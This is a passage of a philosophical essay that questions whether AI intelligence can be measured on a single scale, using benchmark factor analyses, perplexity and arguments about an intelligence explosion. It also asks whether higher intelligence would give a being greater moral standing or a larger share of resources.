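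This is a sensible way to describe what developers want, but putting a number on generality still requires someone to choose weights. The proposed average over tasks depends on how often each task is assumed to come up, which is another way of weighting them. Another proposed measure depends on how success is spread over tasks of different difficulty, and it counts a narrower spread as more general. By that formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is about 30 times as general as one that solves every task up to difficulty 10. The second system can do everything the first can and much more, so the generality score would have to be combined with a measure of capability, and someone would have to decide how.

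## Whether AI systems are improving along one dimension

It makes sense to summarize AI models with a single index if models that score higher on one benchmark also tend to score higher on others. Researchers have tested this using Spearman's method, with models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of school subjects.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and maths. They had started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed those that looked like near-copies of others. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated. The correlations averaged 0.73, against about 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

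Ilić and Gignac expected four abilities with a general one above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. The version they kept has a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The choice of tests also strengthened the general factor. No test involved pictures or memory, and the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test. Models also give more consistent results than people, partly because they can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, and this consistency raises correlations. Even on the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, higher than the human figure.

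Newer studies have found the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains and found a general factor in creativity too. This factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance, and for 76.8% after the researchers removed differences in on-the-spot reasoning.

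*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an apparent exception, an earlier analysis of 29 models in which Ryan Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51, so an analyst could easily place a general factor above them, as later analysts did with Thurstone's abilities. Step 1 of the argument, that performances on different tasks are positively correlated, therefore holds for language models at least as well as it does for people.

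### Release dates

Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have spent longer at school. Age has a similar effect in a sample that mixes old and new AI models. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to separate the effect of time from other effects. Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, but 19 models had results on all five core benchmarks, which cover exam questions in many subjects, school arithmetic, competition maths, short programs and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance.

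Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. If it accounted for 60% in all five, and the benchmarks had nothing else in common, every pair would correlate at 0.6 and the first component would account for 68% of the variance. A large part of Krakauer's 90% could therefore be due to release date.

Krakauer then compared each model's scores with those expected for its release date. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, and the average correlation was 0.71. So a model that scored higher than expected on one benchmark tended to do so on the others too. This is the best evidence that the general factor is more than a by-product of progress, though 19 models is a small sample.

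### A fall from 92% to 64%

The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from splitting the models into four periods and analysing four of the core benchmarks, without the science one, in each:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

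Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in the last period. Krakauer suggests they added a second dimension, separating models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a lot.

The 64% can't support this, because it comes from four models. In a sample this small, large correlations often arise by chance, and four unrelated benchmarks would typically give a first component of around 60%. Krakauer accepts that the result for the last period is only descriptive. He found no statistically significant second component in any of the groups large enough to test. When he added the models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share never fell below 90%, though the time trend inflates that figure.

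The tests may also have caused some of the fall. Krakauer notes that a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once the best ones score above 90%. If four new models all score between 90% and 95%, the gaps between them are largely due to chance, and their correlations with other scores shrink. This is the same range restriction that affected the studies of existing employees.

Krakauer puts more weight on another comparison, in which the share on all five core benchmarks fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. Each figure is based on seven models, so chance could easily have produced the gap.

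Krakauer also argues that the models trade one skill for another underneath the general component, because seven of the ten correlations left after removing it were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the method would give an average of about −0.25 even if no skill came at the expense of another. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what is left of each model's five scores adds up to roughly zero, and a high remainder on one benchmark has to come with low ones elsewhere.

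Among the remainders, competition maths correlated positively with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming problems (0.53), which may reflect narrower abilities below the general one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports similar tentative evidence from a larger set of 39 benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half the variance. A second, only borderline significant, was higher for models that were good at working independently on a computer and bad at vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

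### What makes the scores go together

Hotels with better mattresses tend to serve better breakfasts, because owners with more money improve both. A statistician could extract a general factor of hotel quality that would predict guests' reviews quite well, even though improving the mattresses does not improve the breakfast.

Epoch AI describes two possibilities for AI, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, as with the hotels, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. In the contingent case, the correlations between scores would still have a common cause, but that cause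 would be the developer's budget, so step 2 of the argument, that one capacity causes the correlations, would be false.

Krakauer gives other reasons why a general factor among models may not mean what it means among people. Models train on overlapping collections of text from the internet, and developers know the benchmarks and aim at them. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, add that a benchmark score mixes what a system can do with what its training text happened to include, and that some test questions are known to be in that text. A larger collection of text could contain more answers about both history and law, which would raise scores in both subjects together without any gain in reasoning. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement.

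Models also resemble one another in ways that people do not, because many of those on Hugging Face are adaptations of a few originals. Ilić and Gignac dropped 85% of the models, partly by comparing names, but two adaptations of one original can have very different names. A few families of models could therefore still account for much of the pattern. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which uses factor analysis on models, calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive.

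Epoch AI suggests testing whether AI systems are improving along one dimension by using a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into the training data. Haznitrama and colleagues came close by giving ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. One was Raven's matrices, a standard test of on-the-spot reasoning in which the test-taker completes a grid of shapes. Accuracy on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but with ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The combined score on all three tests correlated with the same average at 0.86. So the general factor seems to extend to some unfamiliar tests, though perhaps not to the kind of puzzle that psychologists value most.

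### Altman's logarithm

In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Sam Altman wrote that an AI model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", mainly computing power and data. By this formula, each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence.

"The same amount" requires an interval scale. Here are three ways of scoring the same three models:

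| Resources | Logarithm | Square of the logarithm | Resources themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 9 | 1,000 |

All three scores put the models in the same order. On the first score, the second tenfold increase in resources adds as much intelligence as the first increase did, while on the last it adds ten times as much, because intelligence is proportional to resources. We can't tell which score is right from a test that only ranks models, so Altman's claim is incomplete until someone specifies how to score intelligence.

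Ilić and Gignac's data look a little like Altman's curve. The general factor rose steeply as models grew to about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and more slowly after that. But the factor is calculated from percentages of correct answers, which can't exceed 100, so the curve would eventually have to flatten no matter how intelligence grew.

Altman also wrote that the economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" grows faster than exponentially. Notes from the Circus objects that this phrase also assumes equal steps of intelligence. Altman could avoid the objection by combining his two statements. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, and value rises faster than exponentially with intelligence, then value eventually rises faster than any fixed power of resources. Economists could test this bold claim about money without measuring intelligence.

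### A number with its own units

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure of progress that has units. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in unseen text, with lower values being better. On OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4 among 2.5.

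Pachocki's account is the best evidence for the deep view. As the number fell, models learned to hold a conversation, then to reason in steps. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI had been giving its models open maths problems for over a year, and important results began after it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which values. Separate work on each ability can't easily explain this, although OpenAI also trains its models further after this stage.

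The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from further training and from reasoning before answering. A single scale based on perplexity would therefore show almost no gain in intelligence over a period when models became far more capable.

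The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki concedes weaknesses in the metric, including that perplexity does not map directly onto tasks and that nobody knows its lowest achievable value. Developers also test on different text, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider their scores directly comparable.

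Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares measures like log-perplexity to reaction time in people. Reaction time has exact units and correlates weakly with intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever. Similarly, a drop of 0.08 in log-perplexity is always the same improvement in prediction, but it need not be the same increase in intelligence.

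### Whether there is anything to explode

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could then build a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

People often picture this as a curve that shoots upwards. Suppose that a system's intelligence starts at 1 and grows each year at a rate equal to its own square. A system at 2 then improves four times as fast as a system at 1, and intelligence reaches infinity after exactly one year. Now suppose that somebody else scores the same system as 2 minus 1 divided by its intelligence:

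| Time | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| Half a year | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 years | 10 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 years | 100 | 1.99 |

Both scores rank the system's versions in the same order. The first grows explosively, while the second rises by one point a year towards a maximum of 2. Unless intelligence has an interval scale, neither curve is more correct than the other.

Real measures of AI have the same problem. Lewis notes that on METR's time horizon, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 reached 719. If minutes were units of intelligence, that single update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined.

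Whether AI progress has sped up depends on the measure. Epoch AI saw an acceleration around 2024 on several metrics, but none on an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. One explanation, according to Epoch AI, is that developers had not aimed their recent training at such problems. Lewis suspects that the apparent acceleration comes from the tests, because newer benchmarks separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, which could make the same improvement look larger. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive.

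Good's argument can survive without a scale of intelligence, because the loop he described runs through one activity, designing machines, and progress in that activity can be measured in proper units. One example is the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed perplexity. If AI halves that amount in a year, halves it again in the next six months, and again in the three months after that, training efficiency is growing explosively. Some limit would eventually stop this growth, but a great deal could happen first.

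Pachocki's forecast has this more modest form. He thinks an avalanche of advances in the first stage of training could come as soon as 2027. This forecast can turn out to be wrong because it is about a number that OpenAI tracks. The number fell much faster in 2026, but OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. If AI is contingent, a system could become extraordinarily good at AI research without improving much at diplomacy or plumbing, so the explosion would be real but limited to a narrow range of abilities.

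### Danger without a scale

Some critics conclude that nothing is rising, or at least no single thing. Krakauer would have researchers study how many dimensions intelligence has, and thinks that the field is heading towards more of them. This leaves plenty of claims about progress standing, because they need less than a scale of intelligence:

| Claim | What it needs | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
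| Newer leading models beat older ones on nearly every task tested | An order on each task | Yes |
| Models that are good at one benchmark tend to be good at others | Positive correlations | Yes, among language models |
| One underlying ability is rising | Evidence about the cause | Undecided |
| Prediction is improving, or horizons are lengthening | Units for that measure | Yes, for that measure |
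| Intelligence is doubling, or grows as the log of resources | An interval or ratio scale of intelligence | Nobody has such a scale |

The gains behind the first claim are large. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year on exam questions and 34 points a year on competition maths.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably kill everybody, but they don't think their argument requires intelligence to be a single quantity. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the book's companion site, they answer "No" and grant that more computing power may not always produce smarter AI or more power. But they say that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and humans still far surpass chimpanzees. In their view, an AI could likewise have limits and weak spots and still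 far surpass us.

This is a good reply to the critics. A hospital that fears an attack on its computers needs to know whether an AI system can break in, not how intelligent the system is overall. The same goes for usefulness, since a firm that wants its accounts done needs a system that can do accounts. But the comparison with chimpanzees shows only that a huge gap is possible without a single scale. Whether AI will open such a gap depends on how far each of the relevant abilities can improve.

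Dangers are harder to foresee if AI systems don't improve along a single dimension. If AI is deep, a sudden improvement in maths is a sign that hacking skill is probably improving too. If it is contingent, safety testers have to check each dangerous ability separately and could miss one they didn't think to test. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better.

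A limit of this kind only requires ranking systems by perplexity, not measuring how much harm each could do. But it works only if danger rises as perplexity falls. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 at almost the same perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build something much more dangerous.

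## Whether a more intelligent being has higher moral standing

Step 5 of the argument is that a more intelligent mind has a stronger claim on resources. The simplest defense of this step is that such a mind has higher moral standing, meaning that its interests count more, for its own sake, when someone decides what to do. If steps 1 to 4 held and a perfect meter gave every person, animal and machine a number for its intelligence, would a higher number bring higher standing?

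Nearly everyone thinks a firefighter who can save either a woman or a mouse from a burning house should save the woman. Her being human can't be the whole reason. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, imagines aliens that look like green slime but reason and make choices as we do. It would be wrong to treat them like mice just because they belong to another species. The usual reason for ranking humans above other animals is that humans can reason and plan, and these aliens can too. If mental capacity gives the woman higher moral standing than the mouse, a being with more of it should apparently have higher standing still.

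### Kagan's hierarchy

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan argues that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and that beings with more of those features count for more unless something special prevents it. He concludes that people count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish. His opponents, whom he calls unitarians, hold that a given amount of pain matters equally whether a person or a mouse feels it.

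Kagan also argues that unitarians get strange results about fairness. Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Suppose a person's well-being is 80, a mouse's is 2 because its life has room for much less, and benefits count in inverse proportion to the recipient's well-being. A small pleasure then counts 40 times as much for the mouse as for the person, so we would have to put mice first in almost everything. A hierarchy can avoid this by giving the mouse a fortieth of a person's standing and dividing its well-being by that fraction, which makes its adjusted well-being 80 too.

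Applying the same correction to people would be ugly. If a man with an intellectual disability had half his neighbour's standing and half her well-being, he would count as equally well off and lose his claim to extra help.

Kagan bases moral standing mainly on the capacity for well-being and the capacity to set and pursue goals, so his hierarchy is not quite a ranking by intelligence. A brilliant being that felt little and wanted nothing might rank low. To illustrate the idea, he sorts animals into five levels, with dolphins, whales, squid and great apes at the top. Most birds share the fourth level with fish and reptiles, which seems too low for ravens, given how well they do on tests designed for apes. Kagan admits that he knows too little about animals to draw the real divisions. He also calls our treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions", since a being with lower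 standing than a person can still matter a lot.

### The same reasoning applied to people

The philosopher Peter Singer noticed that this reasoning seems to undermine human equality. Mental capacities vary by degree, so if they place humans above chimpanzees, they also seem to place some humans above others. Arneson calls this the Singer Problem. A solution would have to explain why mental capacities rank humans above other animals but don't rank some humans above others. It would also have to deal with Jeremy Bentham's observation that a grown horse or dog is "beyond comparison a more rational" animal than a month-old baby.

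Someone might object that nobody has a fair test for comparing horses with babies. Arneson answers that, if so, human abilities would be different from animal ones, not superior, and the reason for ranking humans higher would no longer hold.

Kagan thinks the differences in moral standing among ordinary adults are trivial beside the gap between a person and a fly, so we can ignore them in practice. But if two patients are equally ill and a hospital has one dose of a drug, even a slight difference in standing would break the tie in favor of the patient who ranks higher.

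Kagan's fuller answer is that moral rules have to suit creatures with our limited knowledge and motivation. People can't keep track of hundreds of levels of standing, so the best rules probably contain about half a dozen, with all ordinary adults on the same one. The perfect meter would undermine this part of the answer, because anyone could read off a person's exact level. The rest of his answer is that people may be unable to bring themselves to treat their neighbours as lesser beings, but Goddard and slaveholders such as Jefferson readily treated people that way.

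### Whether all murders are equally wrong

In *Challenges to Human Equality*, McMahan (2008) approaches the question through the ethics of killing. Most people believe that murder is equally wrong whatever the victim's intelligence, age or temperament. In an earlier book, McMahan tried to accommodate this belief with a two-tier view. Below a certain threshold of mental capacity, how wrong it is to kill a being depends on the strength of its interest in continuing to live. Above the threshold, all beings have equal worth, and killing any innocent one is equally wrong.

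McMahan now thinks there are serious problems with the view that everyone above some threshold of mental capacity has equal moral standing. Children develop gradually, so it is hard to believe that each of us became everyone's equal at a particular moment. If the threshold is low enough to include very young children, it should also include chimpanzees. The view also treats killing differently from every other injury. Breaking someone's leg is worse than breaking their toe because it does more harm. Death usually takes far more from a 20-year-old than from a 90-year-old, yet the view holds that killing one is as wrong as killing the other.

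He therefore considers a view with two thresholds. Suppose mental capacity runs from 0 to 100 and the thresholds are at 20 and 60. We may then sacrifice a being at 10 to prevent a greater harm to others. A being at 40 has more protection, so the harm we prevent must be several times greater. From 60 upwards, everyone has the same, very strong protection. A growing child gains protection gradually.

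The upper threshold still raises a puzzle. It seems odd that we could never sacrifice a person at 61 to save any number of beings at 59, since beings at 59 are nearly the same as that person. But if we could, we could also sacrifice a person at 100 to save them, because everyone above 60 has the same protection.

McMahan could drop the thresholds and let protection rise steadily with capacity, but he finds that result "profoundly counterintuitive". He adds that weighting people's interests by mental capacity would be hard without an upper limit to the scale, and human capacity doesn't seem to have one.

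When people rank human lives, they seem to care about virtue rather than intelligence. McMahan asked his students whether to save a virtuous person or a murderer of the same age who has served his sentence, is no longer dangerous and feels no remorse. They all chose the virtuous person. He suspects that many people would also save an elderly saint before a wicked young man, although the young man has more life to lose.

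McMahan concludes that our belief in equality rests on "distressingly insecure foundations". This is a problem for egalitarians, but it gives little support to a ranking by intelligence. We can be more certain that murdering a less intelligent person is as wrong as murdering a more intelligent one than we can be of any theory that explains why.

### Singer's equal consideration

Singer's own solution is to give up the ranking. Every being that can feel has interests, and similar interests count equally whoever has them, so a rat's toothache matters as much as an equally bad toothache in a child. The firefighter should still save the woman, because she has plans and friendships that a mouse lacks and so has more to lose. On this view, intelligence matters only when it affects what a being has at stake.

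Arneson points out that, on Singer's view, if a rat's toothache were slightly worse than a child's, we should spare the rat and let the child suffer. Singer accepts results like this because he doesn't trust common sense about animals. He has a point, since people have strong motives to underrate animals they eat, poison and experiment on.

Arneson's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a genius may have richer interests than an average person, just as a person has richer interests than a baboon. Beings with "fancier interests" would then get better treatment, and the inequality Singer had rejected would return. How much of it returns depends on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure counts, a physicist has no advantage over a football fan who enjoys life as much. If the highest intellectual achievements outweigh everything else, most people's interests would hardly count.

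Still, Singer's view makes favouring the intelligent much harder to justify, because one must show, for each benefit, that the cleverer person has more at stake. It is hard to see why a cleverer person's toothache would hurt more, or why she would need a warm house more.

Allegri (2021) argues in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?* that the choice between Kagan's and Singer's approaches makes little practical difference. Both philosophers would save the woman from the fire, and both condemn most of what people now do to animals.

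### Rawls's range property

The American philosopher John Rawls proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that two capacities, for forming an idea of a good life and for a sense of justice, give equal standing to everyone who has them to a minimum degree. Having more of either capacity makes no difference. Rawls called meeting this minimum a range property, because everyone within the range has it equally. Similarly, a driver who made no mistakes in the driving test gets the same licence as one who barely passed.

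It makes sense to ignore the difference between the two drivers because the licence is there to keep dangerous drivers off the road. Arneson objects that Rawls gives no such reason. If height determined standing, and everyone over six feet were a first-class citizen, we would need to explain why someone seven feet tall didn't rank higher than someone barely six feet. Replacing the sharp line with a grey area doesn't help, because we would still have to justify ignoring the differences above it.

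Others have looked for a capacity that a being either has or lacks. Harry Frankfurt suggested that persons, unlike other beings, want particular desires of theirs to win out, as when a smoker wants the wish to quit to prevail over the urge to smoke. Arneson imagines two kinds of deer that are alike except that one has a passing wish, when in heat, that its urge to graze would stop. That wish hardly makes it a person. Followers of Immanuel Kant might suggest the capacity to set oneself a goal. Arneson imagines a being that sets itself a goal only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the goal is to have lunch. We value setting sensible goals at a reasonable pace, and some people do that better than others.

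### Carter's reason for not looking

The political philosopher Ian Carter gives a reason that Rawls left out. He thinks that respecting people means treating them as opaque, that is, dealing with them as agents without looking inside them to grade the capacities that make them agents. Someone who rated her friends' rationality before deciding how much each one mattered would insult all of them, including the one she rated highest.

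Carter's *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021) does not deny that these capacities differ, but argues that societies construct standing and ought to base it on the range property, not directly on the varying capacities beneath it. His *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019) answers the worry that this would forbid ordinary judgements about people. On one version of his view, individuals must not grade one another's basic capacities as agents, and the state must not grade those or some less basic ones. A teacher could presumably still mark an essay, but a government that handed out votes by mental age, as Goddard wanted, would wrong its citizens even if its tests were accurate.

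Carter's argument therefore holds up better against the perfect meter than Kagan's appeal to our limitations does, because it is a reason not to use the meter. Its weak point is the threshold, since someone has to assess the capacities of people near it to find out which side they are on. It is also unclear how Carter could answer someone who asks why societies should construct standing in this way, because refusing to look at a difference doesn't show that it is unimportant.

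### Equality without a shared capacity

The capacities in these theories are mostly intellectual, and Arneson wonders whether that is a mistake. We don't revere science fiction's highly intelligent but entirely ruthless aliens, so perhaps we value people partly for sympathy, friendliness and love. Standing would then not depend on intelligence alone, but people would still be unequal because they also differ in kindness. Arneson says he falls as far short of Mother Teresa in kindness as he does of Einstein in intelligence.

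As Galeotti (2018) explains, Andrea Sangiovanni provisionally assumes that people are equal, rather than looking for a property they all share, and examines what goes wrong when someone violates that equality. He answers, roughly, that treating people as inferior is a form of cruelty because it attacks their sense of themselves. A less intelligent person can suffer this as badly as a more intelligent one.

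This explains well why Goddard's talk of people on lower mental levels was objectionable. It explains less well why interests should count equally when nobody is being humiliated, as when a doctor privately chooses which of two unconscious patients to treat. It also leaves open what we owe to people who have little sense of self to attack.

### People with severe intellectual disabilities

Some people have intellectual disabilities so severe that they will never reach Rawls's minimum, and some animals have greater mental capacities than they do. If measured intelligence decided moral standing, these people would rank below some dogs and pigs. Anyone who thinks intelligence raises moral standing has to accept this or explain how to avoid it.

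Kagan thinks that people with very severe impairments have lower standing than other people, but higher standing than animals with the same capacities, because they could have been persons. He adds that workable rules might give ordinary standing to people in all but the most extreme cases. His appeal to what could have been is puzzling, since a man who could have been king has no royal authority. Kagan also rejects Singer's principle of equality largely because it gives intuitively wrong answers about mice. The intuition that a severely disabled child matters as much as any other child is at least as strong as the one about mice, and it is not obvious why we should give it up instead.

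Another answer is that standing comes from the kind of being someone is. The philosopher Rahul Kumar argues that the characteristic human life includes the development of reason, and that this determines how we should treat every human, including those who never develop it. On one reading, all humans have a built-in direction towards rationality, even when something blocks it. McMahan replies that this may be false of some people. If a fetus lacks the genes that would build a typical human brain, nothing in it is directed towards rationality. A future therapy might supply those genes, but a therapy might also make a kitten rational, and nobody concludes from this that kittens are our equals. McMahan also doubts that such a genetic difference could matter so much, since it would mean that of two people with equally severe disabilities, only the one who had the normal genes but whose development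 was blocked would be our equal.

Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, rejects the search for a capacity that qualifies someone for moral standing. She thinks moral standing can come from relationships. Every person is some mother's child, and treating that child as worthless also wrongs the person who cared for her. Parents don't owe their children love in proportion to their talents, and Kittay thinks belonging to the human community is like belonging to a family in this respect. She also objects that philosophers who compare people like Sesha to animals often know very little about such people, including their capacity for affection and their enjoyment of music.

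The usual reply is that relationships create reasons only for those inside them. A mother has a special duty to her own daughter, but that doesn't explain why a stranger, or a visitor from another planet, should care about the girl. Some people also love their dogs like children. Arneson makes a related objection to the idea that each species may favour its own members. If favouring them were a duty, a Martian who wanted to save ten ordinary humans instead of one Martian with dementia would have to let the humans die. If it is only permitted, it doesn't guarantee anyone equal standing. People have used similar appeals to group loyalty to defend racism.

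I think these replies show that Kittay's account is incomplete, but they don't justify ranking people by intelligence. Kittay can say that a stranger should recognise the value of the care the child has received, even though he did not give it. Her point about ignorance also stands, because a measure of intelligence would miss much of what makes these lives good. Singer's view captures some of this, since it gives full weight to a disabled person's pains and pleasures however well she reasons. But it gives the same weight to a pig's, and Kittay wants more than that for her daughter.

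### Beings that might stand above humans

Philosophers often describe humans as having "full" moral status, as if nothing could have more. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel gives three ways this might be wrong. A being could have much more of what gives humans their standing, such as rationality or the capacity for pleasure and pain. It could have some other property that we can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Or it could be a being we don't know how to count.

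Schwitzgebel points out that people who feel stronger joys and sorrows than their even-tempered friends don't deserve more moral consideration, and neither do people who are more rational. The natural explanation is that being above some threshold in these capacities is enough for full moral standing. If so, a superintelligent machine would also be above the threshold and would be our moral equal, even if it had more of these capacities than we do.

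A defender of the machine's higher standing could answer that it has so much more rationality than we do that the difference becomes one of kind. This is possible, but it means that standing is equal across the human range and starts rising again just beyond it. Kagan finds it hard to see what would be so special about the range that humans happen to occupy. He calls the possibility that superior beings would count for more than us humbling but not unacceptable. The defender could also say that the machine has equal standing but more at stake, because it would get far more well-being out of the same resources. Its intelligence would then matter only if it produced the well-being.

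Our moral standing need not fall if a being with higher standing exists. McMahan allows that aliens with much greater mental capacities might have stronger protection against being killed for the sake of others. Humans could keep all their present protections, although such an alien might take priority in a direct conflict with a human.

The intelligence meter would be little help with Schwitzgebel's other two possibilities. It couldn't detect a property that we have no idea of, or count beings that divide and merge. Suppose an artificial person splits into a hundred copies, each with the same score as the original, and the copies later merge. It is unclear whether its interests should count once, a hundred times or something in between. Schwitzgebel suggests that the answer may vary with the purpose, so the being might count as one person for some decisions and more than one for others.

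### Intelligence without feeling

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who reject the linear model of intelligence, argue that the strangeness of AI systems complicates judgments about their moral standing. If intelligence matters morally in itself, a system could deserve consideration, yet people could overlook it because its abilities don't look like ours. But intelligence may matter only because it usually accompanies something else, such as sentience, the capacity for feelings like pleasure and pain. An unfamiliar mind may have one without the other.

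Intelligence might be a guide to sentience in the way that height is a fair guide to age among children. Height works because children grow in similar ways, and nobody would use it to compare the ages of a pony and a cat. The animals we think of as clever also tend to be the ones whose feelings we recognise most easily. But a machine built to write software and prove theorems has a very different history from an animal's, so its intelligence score might not be evidence that it feels anything.

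To test which of the two matters, suppose the firefighter in the burning house has to choose between the mouse and a computer that scores higher than any human on intelligence tests but feels and wants nothing. She might save the computer because it is useful or expensive, but it is hard to see how saving it would benefit the computer itself. If it would not, then intelligence alone gives the computer no moral standing, and the woman's claim to be saved before the mouse must rest on something else about her mind.

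A machine with real goals of its own would be a harder case, because Kagan thinks a being that sets and pursues its own goals could have standing even if it felt nothing. A machine could also turn out to suffer, yet get the same score on the perfect meter as one that felt nothing. Anyone deciding what we owe the two machines would need a different measurement.

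## What each principle for dividing resources would need to measure

Even if every being in question has equal moral standing, those with higher intelligence scores could still be due a larger share of resources if they benefited more from resources, contributed more, deserved more, or were better at deciding for others. Each of these reasons needs its own measurement, and someone would have to show that an intelligence score is a good stand-in for it.

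### Dividing 100 units

Utilitarians think we should maximize total well-being. Suppose they have 100 units of a resource to divide between Ida and Tom. Ida's well-being is the square root of her share, and Tom's is three times the square root of his, so each extra unit adds less to its owner's well-being than the one before.

In the best division, one more unit would add as much to Ida's well-being as to Tom's. Another unit adds about 1/(2√x) to Ida's well-being when she has x units, and about 3/(2√y) to Tom's when he has y units. These gains are equal when √y = 3√x, so Tom should have nine times as much as Ida.

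| Rule | Ida's share | Tom's share | Ida's well-being | Tom's well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 28.5 | 31.6 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 21.2 | 28.3 |
| Equal well-being | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 19.0 |

Because Tom is efficient, he gets nine tenths of the resources under one rule and one tenth under another. The table covers only some of the options, since egalitarians disagree about what to equalise. Animal Ethics, an animal advocacy organisation, distinguishes equality of well-being, of resources and of opportunity.

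These calculations don't use intelligence. An intelligence score would help only if it predicted the 1 and the 3. Suppose Ida has the higher score, and someone who assumes that clever people benefit more gives her 90 units. The total falls to 19.0, 40% below the best.

A richer mental life is not enough to justify a larger share either. Suppose that Tom's intelligence gives him 20 points of well-being whatever he owns, because he enjoys thinking about mathematics, and that he otherwise benefits from resources exactly as Ida does. His well-being is then 20 + √y. Total well-being is now greatest when each gets 50 units, because the 20 points don't depend on Tom's share.

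The greatest-total rule also needs more than a ranking of well-being levels. If we square every well-being figure, all the levels stay in the same order, but Ida's well-being becomes equal to her share and Tom's becomes nine times his. The greatest total then comes from giving Tom everything. The rule of equal well-being still gives Ida 90 units and Tom 10, because it depends only on when the two are equally well off.

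Goddard's claim that a labourer could not enjoy a better home was a claim about numbers like Ida's 1 and Tom's 3. Testing it would mean giving similar homes to people with different scores and measuring how much each person's life improved. High scorers may gain less from extra money than low scorers, because they tend to earn more and an extra unit usually does less for someone who already has a lot. If two people both have well-being equal to the square root of what they own, another unit adds about 0.05 for the one with 100 units and about 0.025 for the one with 400.

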